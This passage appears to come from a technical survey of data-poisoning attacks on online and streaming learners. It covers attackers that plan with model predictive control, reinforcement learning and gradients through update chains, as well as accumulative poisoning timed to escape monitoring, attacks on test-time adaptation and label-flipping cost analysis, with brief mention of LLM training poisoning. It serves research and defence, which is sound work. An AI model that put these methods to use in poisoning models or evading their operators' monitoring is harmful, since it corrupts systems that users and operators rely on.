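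The teacher's count is still useful as a lower limit. If every example in an attack on the same learner, including the honest ones, stays within the same bounds, the teacher could have chosen that sequence too, so the attack cannot reach the target in fewer steps. The number of extra steps a real attack needs depends on the clean stream, which also affects how much a greedy attacker loses by not planning.

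The teacher's schedule is also fragile because it depends only on the time step, not on the learner's current state. Lessard and colleagues warn that even small numerical errors accumulate until the learner is off the planned path. They suggest computing the path in advance and keeping the learner on it with model predictive control, which replans after each step.

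## Planning an attack when the future data are unknown

A realistic attacker does not know the future data or the distribution P that generates them. Zhang and colleagues show that such an attacker can still plan by estimating P from the data seen so far and revising the plan after every step.

### Estimate, plan, act, repeat

The method is model predictive control, which engineers use widely in the car, aerospace and petrochemical industries. At each step, the attacker goes through the same loop:

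1. Record the clean point that has just arrived, and add it to the points collected so far. The collection may include points from before the attack began.
2. Form an estimate P̂ of the distribution, for example by giving every recorded point equal probability.
3. Work out the best alterations for the next h steps, assuming that future points come from P̂.
4. Pass on the first altered point, discard the rest of the plan, observe the learner's new model and start again.

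The attacker sees each point before altering it, so the attack doesn't contaminate the estimate.

Replanning corrects for wrong guesses about the data. It also means the attacker never carries out the last few steps of a plan of limited length, where altering data seems pointless because most of the harm would come after the plan ends. But a short plan still undervalues every alteration. For the averaging learner with the step size (η = 0.01) and discount factor (γ = 0.99) that Zhang and colleagues used, a 20-step plan includes only about a third of the discounted effect of an alteration, while an 80-step plan includes about four fifths.

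### Two ways to solve the estimated problem

Finding the best policy for P̂ means averaging over every possible future, which is rarely practical. Zhang and colleagues offer two ways round this.

The planner uses nonlinear programming, which means minimising a cost subject to equations that need not be linear. It looks only h steps ahead, draws a single future from P̂ and treats it as certain. It then searches for a sequence of altered points aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁ that minimises

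Σ γ^(τ−t) g(θ_τ, z_τ, a_τ), summed from τ = t to t+h−1

where the learner's update rule links each model to the next. A general-purpose solver can do this for problems of modest size. With 30 features and h = 80, it has 2,400 numbers to choose at every step.

Zhang's thesis reports that one sampled future was enough in practice. A small step size probably helps. With η = 0.01, the standard deviation of the averaging learner's model is only about 7% of the data's, so most sampled futures lead to similar plans. The attacker also draws a new future at every step, so errors caused by unusual samples tend to cancel out.

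The alternative is to learn a policy once and reuse it. Zhang and colleagues do this with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a reinforcement learning method for actions that can vary continuously. It trains two neural networks together:

- The actor is the policy. It takes the current model and the arriving point, and outputs an altered point.
- The critic takes a state s and an action a, and estimates the total discounted cost, Q(s, a), of taking that action and then following the actor.

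The attacker can train the actor and critic on a simulated learner that receives points from P̂. After a simulated step, the algorithm moves the critic's estimate Q(s, a) towards g(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the actor outputs there. This target is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation, with the actor's action in place of the best one. The algorithm then computes how a small change in the action would change the critic's estimate, and adjusts the actor to lower the estimated cost.

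Zhang and colleagues recommend the planner for moderately sized problems in which the learner updates rarely, such as once a day. They recommend the learned policy for large problems with frequent updates, because once trained, it produces each altered point almost immediately. Zhang's thesis adds that DDPG needs no formula for the update rule, so it also applies to black-box learners. But the attacker would still need a learner to train the policy on, and the policy takes the learner's current model as an input.

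### What ignorance can cost

Suppose the attacker finds the best policy for the estimated distribution and uses it on the real stream. Zhang and colleagues prove that its expected total cost exceeds the lowest achievable cost by at most

γ · C_max · ε / (1−γ)²

Here ε is the absolute difference between P̂ and P, summed over all possible data points. It is 0 for a perfect estimate and 2 if the two distributions have no points in common. C_max is the largest possible cost of a single step, where the smallest is zero.

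The other factors come from how an error in the estimate spreads. An error of ε puts a share ε/2 of the probability in the wrong place. In the worst case, that share moves from futures that cost nothing to futures that cost C_max at every step, a discounted total of C_max/(1−γ). The attacker sees the current point, so the mistake affects only later steps, which contributes a factor of γ. The same mistake can recur at every step, which multiplies the total by another 1/(1−γ). The result doubles because the attacker may both underestimate the cost of the chosen policy and overestimate the cost of the best one.

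At γ = 0.99, the bound is 9,900 · C_max · ε. But no policy can have a total cost above 100 · C_max, so the bound is uninformative unless ε is below about 0.01.

Zhang and colleagues also give a version for finite data. If the stream draws at random from N distinct points and the attacker has seen n draws, then with probability at least 1−δ the extra cost is at most

(2γC_max / (1−γ)²) · √( ln(2^(N+1)/δ) / 2n )

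The bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as much data. One of the test datasets, Sonar, has 208 examples, and the attacker saw 1,000 draws in advance. With δ = 0.05, the bound is about 5,400 · C_max, or 54 times the largest possible total cost. The attacker would need about 2.9 million draws to bring it below that maximum.

For continuous data, the error of a standard density estimate shrinks as n^(−s/(d+2s)), where n is the number of samples, d is the number of features, and s depends on how smooth the distribution is. With d = 30 and s = 2, halving the error takes about 131,000 times as much data.

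Part of the looseness comes from the method of proof. The bound extends the simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning about the effect of planning with an imperfect model. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until the total exceeds all the probability there is. They derive an exact worst case for the error in predicting a single policy's cost. Doubling it, as above, gives a limit on the attacker's loss of

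2C_max · [ 1/(1−γ) − 1/(1−γ(1−ε/2)) ]

At γ = 0.99, this is informative for ε up to about 0.02 instead of 0.01. That limit is still far too strict to explain how well the attacks work.

A more important reason is that ε counts every error in the distribution, while a good attack may depend on only a few of its properties. For the averaging learner with squared costs, the best policy depends on the future data only through their mean, so other errors in the estimated distribution don't affect the attack. If the data have a standard deviation of 1, an attacker who has seen 1,000 points typically misjudges the mean by about 0.03. With η = 0.1 and λ = 10, this raises the long-run cost per step by about 0.0003, from a base of 1.12. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) reaches a related conclusion for reinforcement learning, that improvements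 have to come from what the simulator is trained to get right rather than from a tighter analysis.

The bound also covers only the attacker's ignorance of P. It assumes that the attacker solves the estimated problem exactly, so it doesn't account for plans that stop after h steps or for a badly trained actor.

### Tests on synthetic and real data

In the synthetic test, the learner groups numbers into two clusters with online soft k-means. It stores a centre for each cluster, and each arriving point pulls both centres towards itself, the nearer one more strongly. The clean data come from two bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The learner's centres start at −2 and +2, and the attacker wants them at −3 and +3, so the clean data pull them away from those targets. Zhang and colleagues ran every attack on the same stream of 500 points, with λ = 10. They give the planner's horizon as 100 steps in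 the text and 80 in the figure legend.

| Attack | Total discounted cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Learned policy | 1,267 |
| Planner | 1,265 |
| Clairvoyant | 1,256 |

The planner therefore achieved 99.6% of the cost reduction that was possible with full knowledge of the stream, and the greedy attack achieved 11%.

The planner made large changes at first, accepting a high immediate penalty to move the centres quickly towards the target, and then much smaller ones to hold them there. The best policy for the averaging learner had the same pattern. The greedy attacker made only slight changes throughout, because at this step size only about a fiftieth of a change's discounted effect appears after a single step.

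The best time to do harm depends on the attacker's goal. The attack in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (2021) suits an attacker who wants a sudden failure. It starts with inconspicuous changes that make the model more sensitive to one later batch. That batch then ruins the model in a single update, before anyone monitoring it can step in. *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery* (2023) explains that spreading the preparation over many updates avoids conspicuous changes to individual examples. Zhang and colleagues tested whole-stream attacks, in which early harm counts for more.

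Zhang and colleagues then ran ten tests on real data, five with the clustering learner and five with logistic regression, the type of classifier used in the spam filter example. The attacker could change the features but not the labels. They drew the starting model and the target at random, and gave both the planner and DDPG 1,000 clean points in advance. Each test lasted 300 steps.

DDPG trained once, before the attack, for 24 hours. To make the comparison fair, Zhang and colleagues chose the planner's horizon so that all 300 steps together took no longer than that, which allowed almost five minutes per data point.

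| Learner | Dataset | Features | Horizon h | Better attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Banknotes | 4 | 80 | Planner |
| Logistic regression | Breast cancer | 9 | 80 | Planner |
| Logistic regression | Cardiotocography | 25 | 20 | Learned policy |
| Logistic regression | Sonar | 60 | 20 | Learned policy |
| Logistic regression | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 20 | Learned policy |
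| Soft k-means | User knowledge | 6 | 80 | Planner |
| Soft k-means | Seeds | 8 | 80 | Planner |
| Soft k-means | Breast cancer | 10 | 80 | Planner |
| Soft k-means | Posture | 11 | 80 | Planner |
| Soft k-means | Handwritten 1s and 7s | 784 | 80 | Planner |

With a horizon of h = 80, the planner matched the clairvoyant attacker in all seven tests, and the learned policy did nearly as well in most of them. The learned policy beat the planner in all three tests where the time limit cut the planner's horizon to 20. That result reflects computing time as much as the methods, since a faster solver would allow longer plans. The greedy attack did only slightly better than no attack in all ten tests.

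The attacker also faced less uncertainty about future data in some of these tests than it would on a live stream. Zhang and colleagues built each stream by drawing from a fixed dataset with replacement. For Sonar, 1,000 draws from 208 examples would miss only one or two on average, so the attacker had already seen almost every point that could arrive.

### Larger models and attackers who know less

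The learners in these tests had at most about 60 parameters, because Zhang and colleagues compressed any dataset with more than 30 features to 30. The data points were drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the attacker knew the update rule and could read the model at every step, and the learner had no defence. Later studies relax some of these conditions, but usually not all at once. For example, Bose and colleagues add a defence but consider only mean estimation and linear classifiers.

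In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) attack much larger models, a convolutional network and a small vision transformer trained to classify images. Their attacker sees the model's weights but not the next clean batch, so it uses a separate set of similar images as a substitute, much as the planner uses P̂. At every training step, the attacker picks a harmful gradient and searches for images that would produce something close to it.

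With plain gradient descent and 1% of each batch poisoned, three of four runs of the convolutional network diverged. The attack was much weaker against Adam, a common update rule that rescales each gradient. Even with 20% poison, the strongest version only slowed training and reduced the best validation accuracy from 67.1% to 61.2%. The transformer, which also trained with Adam, was harder to damage than the convolutional network. The results show that frequent poisoning can work on a neural network, but they don't measure what planning ahead would add, because these attacks target only the current update.

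*Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption of independent data and includes a detector. The attacker alters sensor readings from a physical system, in which each state depends on the one before, while an engineer collects the readings to design a controller. The attacker applies one fixed transformation to all the readings, which leaves the detector's anomaly score unchanged whatever readings arrive. Hiding the attack from the detector therefore doesn't require forecasting future readings, but the attacker has to know the true system, the detector and the design method.

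*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) tests attacks planned on a stand-in model against networks that keep adapting to the unlabelled inputs they receive in use. These attacks worked, but they did less damage than attacks with full access. *Catastrophic Learning* (2026) suggests that an attacker could similarly start by extracting an approximate copy of a model that learns a series of tasks. That copy might go out of date as the real model trains.

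The attacker can also learn from the live system. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists five studies from 2021 to 2025 in which the attacker must learn how to attack a reinforcement learning agent by interacting with it. This is difficult because the agent changes in the meantime. *Learning to Attack* (2026) analyses this change for five bandit algorithms, which learn by trying options and observing rewards. For one that uses a neural network, the change in behaviour over the next τ rounds is at most proportional to √(τ/t) after t rounds. The limit for the next 100 rounds is therefore ten times smaller after 100,000 rounds than after 1,000, so what the attacker has learned stays useful for longer as training continues. There is no such guarantee for a learner that keeps a constant step size.

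## Attacks on online gradient descent: which points in the stream matter

Zhang and colleagues let their attacker alter every data point. Wang and Chaudhuri's clairvoyant attacker may alter at most K examples in a stream of T, so it must choose which ones to alter.

The learner is the spam filter's linear classifier with logistic loss, plus a penalty ½ρ‖w‖² on large weights. Its feasible set confines every feature to the range from −1 to 1. Let F(w) be high when the model w suits the attacker. The problem is then to

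maximise F(w_T) in a final-model attack, or F(w₁) + … + F(w_T) in a whole-stream attack,

where the altered examples stay in the feasible set and every model follows from the one before by the update rule. The attacker has to choose both the positions and the new contents. There are about 2 × 10⁵⁵ ways to pick 40 positions out of 400, so trying them all is out of the question.

### The gradient through a chain of updates

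Attacks on fixed datasets often rely on the gradient of the total loss being zero at the trained model. If the attacker changes one data point slightly, the model's parameters must shift just enough to bring the gradient back to zero, so the attacker can calculate the shift without retraining. This method fails for an online learner because the gradient of the total loss is usually not zero after the last update.

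The attacker can use the chain rule instead. A change to the example xₜ alters the model wₜ₊₁ directly, and through it every later model:

∂F/∂xₜ = ∇F(w_T) · J_{T−1} · J_{T−2} ⋯ Jₜ₊₁ · ∂wₜ₊₁/∂xₜ

Here Jₛ is the matrix ∂wₛ₊₁/∂wₛ, which gives the response of the weights after step s to a small change in the weights before it. Neighbouring examples share almost all of these factors, so the attacker can run the learner forward once, record the models, and then work backwards:

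p_T = ∇F(w_T), and pₜ = pₜ₊₁ Jₜ

Each gradient is then pₜ₊₁ · ∂wₜ₊₁/∂xₜ. With d features, each backward step takes about d² operations, so computing the gradients for a stream of T points takes O(Td²) operations. Multiplying out every product separately would take about T/2 times as long, or 200 times as long for a stream of 400 points.

For logistic loss, the step back works out to

pₜ = (1 − ηρ) pₜ₊₁ − η cₜ (pₜ₊₁·xₜ) xₜ

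where cₜ lies between 0 and ¼ and is largest when the learner is undecided about xₜ. (The paper's appendix prints 2ηρ in place of ηρ, which does not match the penalty it states.) The formula needs no full matrix, so for this learner the cost falls to O(Td).

The vector p is the co-state of control theory, though Wang and Chaudhuri call it a prefix. In discrete time, the Hamiltonian is Hₜ = pₜ₊₁·wₜ₊₁, with wₜ₊₁ written as a function of wₜ and xₜ. Its derivative with respect to wₜ is pₜ, which is the recursion above, and its derivative with respect to xₜ is the gradient that the attacker wants. In the shooting method, the attacker has to guess the co-state at the start of the path. Here the attacker begins with a complete stream, so it can run the learner to the end, where the co-state is ∇F(w_T), then improve the stream and repeat. When no small permitted change to the altered examples helps,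 the examples meet a first-order version of Pontryagin's conditions, but as with the minimum-time paths, this does not prove that they are the best.

An attack on the whole stream only needs an extra term, ∇F(wₜ), at each step of the backward pass. Wang and Chaudhuri saved computing time by including only every tenth model in the attacker's objective.

### Label inversion and three ways to search

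In the tests, the attacker wanted a high error rate. The error rate changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Wang and Chaudhuri replaced it with the logistic loss on 200 labelled examples that the attacker holds separately. They found that simply maximising this loss can produce a classifier that gives every example the same label.

An attacker who followed the gradient of the loss would also spend most of the effort on examples that the learner already gets wrong. The loss changes by only 0.05 per unit of score when the learner has a score of 3 in favour of the right label, but by 0.95 when it has a score of 3 in favour of the wrong one. With label inversion, the attacker flips the labels of the 200 examples and minimises the loss on them. This swaps the two slopes, so the examples that the learner still gets right have the most weight.

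Like the teacher in the minimum-time problem, the attacker loses nothing by keeping every label and altering only the features. Wang and Chaudhuri compared three ways to choose the positions:

- The incremental attack computes the gradient for every example, moves the one with the largest gradient a small step, and repeats until it has altered K examples or stops making progress. This greedy search takes many rounds and can get stuck.
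- The interval attack optimises K consecutive examples together, tries this at different places in the stream, and keeps the place that works best.
- The teach-and-reinforce attack alters a block at the start and then examples at regular intervals. With K = 40 and half the budget for teaching, it alters the first 20 of 400 examples and then every 19th. It tries four ways to split the budget, including one with no opening block.

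### What the tests found

Wang and Chaudhuri used four datasets: artificial points from two bell curves, handwritten 1s and 7s, pictures of sandals and boots, and Spambase emails. They reduced each image to 50 features. Each stream had 400 examples, and the learner started from a classifier already trained on separate data. It reached more than 90% accuracy without an attack. The results are averages over eight runs.

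The incremental and interval attacks did the most damage to the final model, and teach-and-reinforce did the most over the whole stream. Wang and Chaudhuri also tested two baselines, made without using the learner's updates. One used a method designed for fixed datasets and put its examples at random positions. The other flipped labels at the start, at the end or at random, and the paper reported whichever worked best. Except on the artificial data, both baselines did less damage than the best of the new attacks. This comparison does not isolate the effect of timing, because the contents of the baselines' examples were also chosen without using the learner's actual update rule.

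The step size strongly affected which positions in the stream the incremental and interval attacks chose. An example's influence on the final model is roughly its step size multiplied by the fraction of the change that survives the later updates. The comparison below of the first and last examples includes only the shrinkage from the penalty and uses the image-data settings (ρ = 0.4, and η₀ = 0.005 for the constant schedule and 0.1 for the others). The positions listed are those the two attacks chose.

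| Step size at example t | Influence of first example ÷ last | Final-model attack | Whole-stream attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant: η₀ | 0.45 | End | Start or spread out |
| Slow decay: η₀/√t | 4.4 | End | Start or spread out |
| Fast decay: η₀/(ρt) | about 230 | Start | Start |

In a whole-stream attack, an early change can damage more models than a late one, which explains the shift towards the start. The incremental attack spread its changes out more on the two image datasets, while the interval attack always made its changes at the start.

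The simple calculation favours early changes, which does not match the result under slow decay. It omits the second term in the formula for pₜ, which represents the corrections that later examples make. If these corrections shrink the attacker's change about as fast as the penalty does, the two ends of the stream have equal influence, and stronger corrections favour the end. With 50 features, ‖x‖² can be as large as 50, so corrections of that strength are plausible. Under fast decay, corrections would have to be about nine times as strong as the penalty to favour the end, so the attack stays at the start.

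All three attacks were more effective under fast decay than under the other schedules. Wang and Chaudhuri conjecture that a learner is vulnerable when its model depends heavily on a few examples. They suggest using the average of the models from the second half of the stream so far, but leave open whether that would help.

The published positions come from attacks that altered 10% of the stream for the image data, 20% for Spambase and 40% for the artificial data. Few outsiders could control that much of a large service's data.

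### From linear classifiers to neural networks

The same backward calculation works for a neural network, but it needs every intermediate model, and a long training run produces too many to store. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) solves this by storing a few models and rerunning parts of the training to recover the others. For T steps and a chosen constant k, the method stores about k·log_k(T) models and runs the training 1 + log_k(T) times. With 1,000 steps and k = 10, that is about 30 stored models and four runs. The method computes exact gradients for networks with billions of parameters.

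They used such gradients to poison a fixed dataset, and cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack had lowered it only to 91%. But the gradients of ordinary training runs were often infinite or useless, so they also had to redesign the training routine, which an attacker usually does not control. Rerunning the training also requires the same data in the same order, so the method suits a clairvoyant attacker.

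In *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, Pang, Yang and colleagues avoid this long calculation. Suppose the learner takes a step of size β on a batch B. To a first approximation, its loss on separate test data changes by

−β ∇L(test) · ∇L(B)

In normal training, the two gradients point in similar directions, so the loss falls. The attacker alters earlier batches to bring the model to a state in which the gradients point in opposing directions. An update on the trigger batch, B, then raises the loss, even if B is clean. Each altered batch has to push the two gradients toward opposing directions while keeping its own gradient close to the clean batch's, so that the model's accuracy stays normal.

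The future model is unknown during the attack, so Pang and colleagues use the current model instead. They therefore choose each step greedily, even though the attack's goal lies later in the stream. They tested the attack on a network already trained for 40 passes through CIFAR-10.

| What the attacker altered | Accuracy before the trigger | Accuracy after it |
|---|---|---|
| Images in the trigger batch only | 83.4% | 80.5% |
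| Images in earlier batches and the trigger | 81.2% | 70.1% |
| The same, with the learner's momentum raised | 81.3% | 69.4% |
| Gradients in earlier updates, clean trigger | 82.1% | 27.7% |

In the first three rows, the attacker could change each pixel by up to a tenth of its range. The momentum setting carries part of each update into the next, and an attacker who controls only the data could not normally raise it. The drop to 27.7% came after 1,000 altered updates in simulated federated learning, where participants send gradients instead of data and a malicious participant can send false ones.

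With data poisoning alone, the attack therefore lowered accuracy by about 11 or 12 points in a single step. This was roughly four times the drop from the poisoned trigger by itself, but accuracy did not collapse. In another test, altering a tenth of each batch still lowered accuracy by 6 points, compared with 12 when the attacker altered every image. The attacker also read the model's state at every step and stopped the preparation if accuracy fell too far.

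Timing matters for large language models too, at least when the poison is random. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports experiments with gibberish and with answers that switch to French, in which the models' sensitivity depended on their size and on how far training had progressed. No attacker chose the timing in these experiments. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies the next stage of training, in which developers turn a language model into an assistant.

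### Models that adapt at test time

Some image classifiers keep adjusting after deployment to cope with conditions such as fog or a worn camera, a practice called test-time adaptation. Every user's input becomes training data, and because the inputs come without labels, the classifiers typically learn from their own predictions.

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) presented the first attack on such models. On ImageNet-C, a set of artificially degraded photographs, malicious images making up 5% of a batch forced a chosen wrong answer on another user's image more than 92% of the time. But the attack works mainly within one batch. Many of these networks rescale each image using the average and spread of the whole batch, so a few strange images change how the network processes the others. In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues ignored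 the weight update when designing the malicious images. They also let the attacker read the current model and the other users' images.

Su, Li and colleagues removed both advantages in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024). Their attacker knows only the original model and uses the outputs it gets for its own inputs to update a stand-in for the live model. In most of their comparisons, this attacker did about as much damage as one who could see the live model.

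The results depended heavily on the adaptation method. Without adaptation, the network misclassified 44% of degraded CIFAR-10 images. TENT, a simple method that adjusts the network to make its predictions more confident, cut the error to 20%, but the strongest attack raised it to 74%, worse than with no adaptation. CoTTA and ROID, which average new weights with older ones, stayed below 20% under every attack in the same test. Su and colleagues also compared placing poisoned batches in a row with spreading them evenly through the stream. Consecutive batches generally did slightly more harm, but for the strongest attack the average error differed by only about one percentage point, so position mattered far less than the choice of adaptation method.

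A slower attack needs no access to the model beyond its predictions. In *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024), the attacker submits ordinary labelled images, notes which ones from a chosen class the model gets wrong, and submits those again. The model trains on its own predictions as labels, so it grows more confident in its wrong answers. Over 500 rounds on degraded CIFAR-10 images, ROID's average error rose from 28% to 37%, and CoTTA's from 31% to 34%. On ImageNet-C, most methods lost little accuracy.

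ROID's resistance to altered images therefore did not extend to resubmitted ones. In a separate test, Hoang and colleagues found that slower weight updates weakened the attack without stopping it. That agrees with Wang and Chaudhuri's view that a model should not depend heavily on a few inputs, but slower updates also make the model adapt more slowly to real changes. The attack is limited in practice because it depends on the learner training on randomly altered copies of its inputs and has to occupy the stream for a long time.

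Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, make these attacks harder to notice by causing errors only on inputs that carry a chosen mark and keeping the overall pattern of predictions close to normal. The attacks had high success rates, and existing defences were only partly effective. Averaging the weights was the most effective defence, but a simple change to the attack restored some of its success.

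In *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, Koziak and Guo (2026) reduce the damage by combining predictions from several altered copies of each input, and describe attacked streams as comparatively underexplored. The attacks tested optimise the current batch or repeat one tactic. None backpropagates through a series of adaptation steps, as Wang and Chaudhuri did for linear classifiers, so an attacker who planned ahead might do more harm than these tests show.

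## What a sequential attack costs compared with a one-shot attack

A one-shot attacker needs to poison the data only once. If the operators train on the poisoned dataset and then stop, the model keeps its fault for as long as it is in use. A learner on a stream keeps receiving clean data, and each clean point undoes a little of the damage. The attacker therefore has two tasks, driving the learner to a bad model and holding it there. A final-model attack requires only the first, while a whole-stream attack requires both. The averaging learner is simple enough that we can calculate exactly how much effort each task takes.

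### Reaching and holding

Let the attacker's effort be the sum of the squared changes, and suppose the aim is to make the final model higher by δ than it would otherwise have been. By the end of the stream, a change u made k steps before the last data point contributes only

η(1−η)ᵏ u

These contributions have to add up to δ. Squaring makes large changes expensive, so the cheapest schedule makes each change proportional to its influence:

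uₖ = δ(2−η)(1−η)ᵏ, at a total cost of δ²(2−η)/η

With η = 0.01, the total effort is 199δ². The attacker moves the last point by 1.99δ and the point 69 steps earlier by half as much. The last 115 points account for 90% of the effort.

When a learner computes the mean of a fixed dataset of 1,000 points, each point has a weight of 1/1,000, so the changes must add up to 1,000δ to shift the mean by δ. The attacker minimizes the cost by moving every point by δ. The total cost is 1,000δ², about five times the cost on the stream.

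The gap is similar for an attacker who must limit how many points they alter. If a filter blocks any change larger than 2δ, a sequential attack can succeed by altering the last 69 points of the stream, while a one-shot attack has to alter 500 of the 1,000 stored points.

Holding the model at its target takes much more perturbation than moving it there. At each step the model's displacement δ shrinks by ηδ, and changing a data point by u restores ηu, so the attacker has to change every point by δ. Over 1,000 steps the squared changes add up to 1,000δ², as much as in the whole one-shot attack, on top of the 199δ² used to reach the target. If the attacker stops, the displacement halves every 69 steps and falls to 1% of δ after about 460.

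| What the attacker achieves | Cost | Largest single change |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts the mean of 1,000 stored points | 1,000δ² | δ |
| Shifts the final model on a stream (η = 0.01) | 199δ² | 1.99δ |
| Holds that model in place for 1,000 more steps | 1,000δ² more | δ |
| Shifts the final model after 1,000 steps with step size 1/t | 1,000δ² | δ |

The lower-cost attack also requires knowing when the model will be used. If a company releases a snapshot every 1,000 steps, an attacker who knows the schedule can keep the cost to 199δ² per release, while one who doesn't has to hold the model in place all the time.

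### What the saving depends on

The fivefold reduction in cost comes from the learner's short memory. With η = 0.01, the variance of the clean model is 1/199 of the data's variance, so the learner is only as precise as a plain average of 199 points. A one-shot attack on 199 stored points would have the same cost as the sequential attack, 199δ².

The same holds for any learner whose model is a weighted sum of the data. If the weights are wᵢ and the data have variance σ², then

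cheapest shift = δ² / Σwᵢ², and variance of the clean model = σ² Σwᵢ²

For a learner of this kind, the product of the attack cost and the learner's variance is always δ²σ². The cost is therefore inversely proportional to the variance, whether the attacker acts once or a thousand times.

With a step size of 1/t, the learner's estimate is an equally weighted average of all the data it has seen, so the order of the data doesn't matter and the attacker's advantage disappears. The learner also loses most of its ability to adapt, because the thousandth point moves the estimate only a thousandth of the way toward that point.

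The advantage returns with a slightly different schedule, the 0.25/t fast decay that Wang and Chaudhuri tested on image data. If the averaging learner used it on 400 points, the first point would have about 97 times the influence of the last, and the smallest sum of squared changes that achieves the shift would be 116δ² instead of 400δ². This fits their finding that learners with fast decay were the most vulnerable and that attacks on them concentrated at the start.

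One proposed remedy is to average the models from the second half of the stream. For the averaging learner with η = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, this raises the cost of a final-model attack from 199δ² to about 620δ². It also reduces the noise by the same factor, but makes the model slower to follow real changes.

### Paying to change labels

Margiotta and colleagues put a price on attacks that change only the labels. They call the source of clean labels the teacher and the learner the student, which has nothing to do with the teacher who picks examples in machine teaching. The attacker replaces each clean label y with

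y + a(y* − y)

where y* is the label that the target model would give. At a = 0 the label is clean, and at a = 1 it matches the target. Each step costs the attacker half the mean squared gap between the learner's predictions and the target's, plus ½CEa². Here E is the mean squared gap between the target labels and the clean ones, which makes C a pure price for changing labels.

Let d be the learner's displacement, from 0 at the clean model to 1 at the target. With very large batches, a linear learner behaves like the averaging learner, and the best long-run attack has the same form as before, with C in place of 1/λ:

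d = a = 1/(C+1)

The displacement changes smoothly with the price, but the accuracy does not. Suppose the attacker wants to flip every label, so that the target model gives the opposite of every clean score. A displacement of d multiplies each clean score by 1 − 2d. As long as d is below ½, the scores shrink but keep their signs, and every classification stays right. Above ½, every sign flips and every classification is wrong. The switch comes at C = 1. (The printed formula for accuracy has the two sides the wrong way round.)

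At C = 1.1, the scores are down to 5% of their clean size but accuracy is still perfect, and at C = 0.9, accuracy is zero. Operators who monitored only accuracy would have no warning of this drop, although the average size of the scores would have been falling all along.

### Batch size and partial control

With small batches, no simple solution to the attacker's full problem exists, so Margiotta and colleagues analysed a greedy attacker who looks one step ahead and applies the same a to the whole batch. For normally distributed inputs and batches of P examples, the average displacement is

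d = 1 / ( PC/(P+2) + 1 )

At C = 1, smaller batches let the attacker move the model further while moving the labels less:

| Batch size P | Displacement d | Average label change a |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 |

This happens because some batches have more influence than others. Let m be the average squared size of a batch's inputs along the line from the clean model to the target, scaled so that its mean is 1. The greedy attacker chooses a in proportion to m, and the model then moves in proportion to a times m. The attack's strength therefore depends on the average of m², which is 1 + 2/P for normal inputs in batches of size P. In a very large batch, m is always close to 1, so the attacker has almost no variation to exploit. An attacker who can choose a separate a for every label gets the single-example result, d = 1/(C/3 + 1), at any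 batch size.

This advantage depends on how the attacker's effort is measured. The penalty depends only on the fraction a, so it is the same for moving a label 25% of the way whether the gap is large or small. But the greedy attacker uses the largest fractions where the gaps are largest. With P = 1 and small steps, the mean squared change in the labels is 0.94E, while an attacker who always used a = 0.75 would reach the same displacement with 0.56E. If the constraint is how odd the altered labels look, small batches may not help the attacker.

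Control over only some of the examples weakens the attack considerably. If the attacker can alter a fraction ρ of each batch and does not compensate for the rest, the displacement becomes

d = 1 / ( PC/(ρP+2) + 1 )

For large batches this is close to 1/(C/ρ + 1), as if C were divided by ρ. With C = 1 and a tenth of the labels (ρ = 0.1), the model moves 9% of the way to the target instead of 50%.

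The formula also assumes that the attacker can push labels past the target. If a cannot exceed 1 and the attacker cannot choose which examples it controls, the average displacement of a linear learner cannot exceed ρ. Under these conditions, an attacker who controls less than half the labels cannot flip the average model's predictions. For a service with millions of users, this limit probably matters more than the collapse at C = 1.

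### Tests on images

The image tests involved telling handwritten 1s from 7s (MNIST) and cats from dogs (CIFAR10). For the digits, Margiotta and colleagues trained every parameter of a logistic regression and of LeNet, a small convolutional network. For cats and dogs, they used VGG11 and ResNet18, two larger networks pretrained on another image collection, and trained only the last layer. Small random rotations made every image new to the learner, and the clean labels were the scores of a network trained on the same task. Each stream ran for 100,000 batches.

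All four learners broadly followed the theory. Displacement rose as C fell, smaller batches were easier to attack, and accuracy collapsed once C dropped below a critical value. For VGG11 and ResNet18, a penalty on large weights kept the displacement above zero when there was almost no attack and below 1 when the attack was very strong. The LeNet results come from single runs because tuning the attack took so long.

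In these tests the attacker could alter every label, knew the update rule and faced no defence. A separate test on the handwritten digits varied the fraction of labels the attacker controlled, and the results agreed well with the general shape of the formula. The tests therefore support the theory's account of how the amount of label alteration and the displacement are related, but they don't show that an outsider could make the alterations required.

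### Two meanings of greedy

The attacker in these tests was greedy, and on synthetic data it did almost as well as a clairvoyant one. Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker, however, did barely better than no attack. Neither paper explains the difference, but the averaging learner suggests a simple reason.

Suppose the attacker chooses u to minimise the effort now plus the harm cost one step later:

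u² + λ(θ′ − 1)², where θ′ = (1−η)θ + ηu

Random variation in the data is left out. Setting the slope to zero gives u = λη(1 − θ′). The model settles where θ = θ′ = u, which means

u = λη / (1 + λη)

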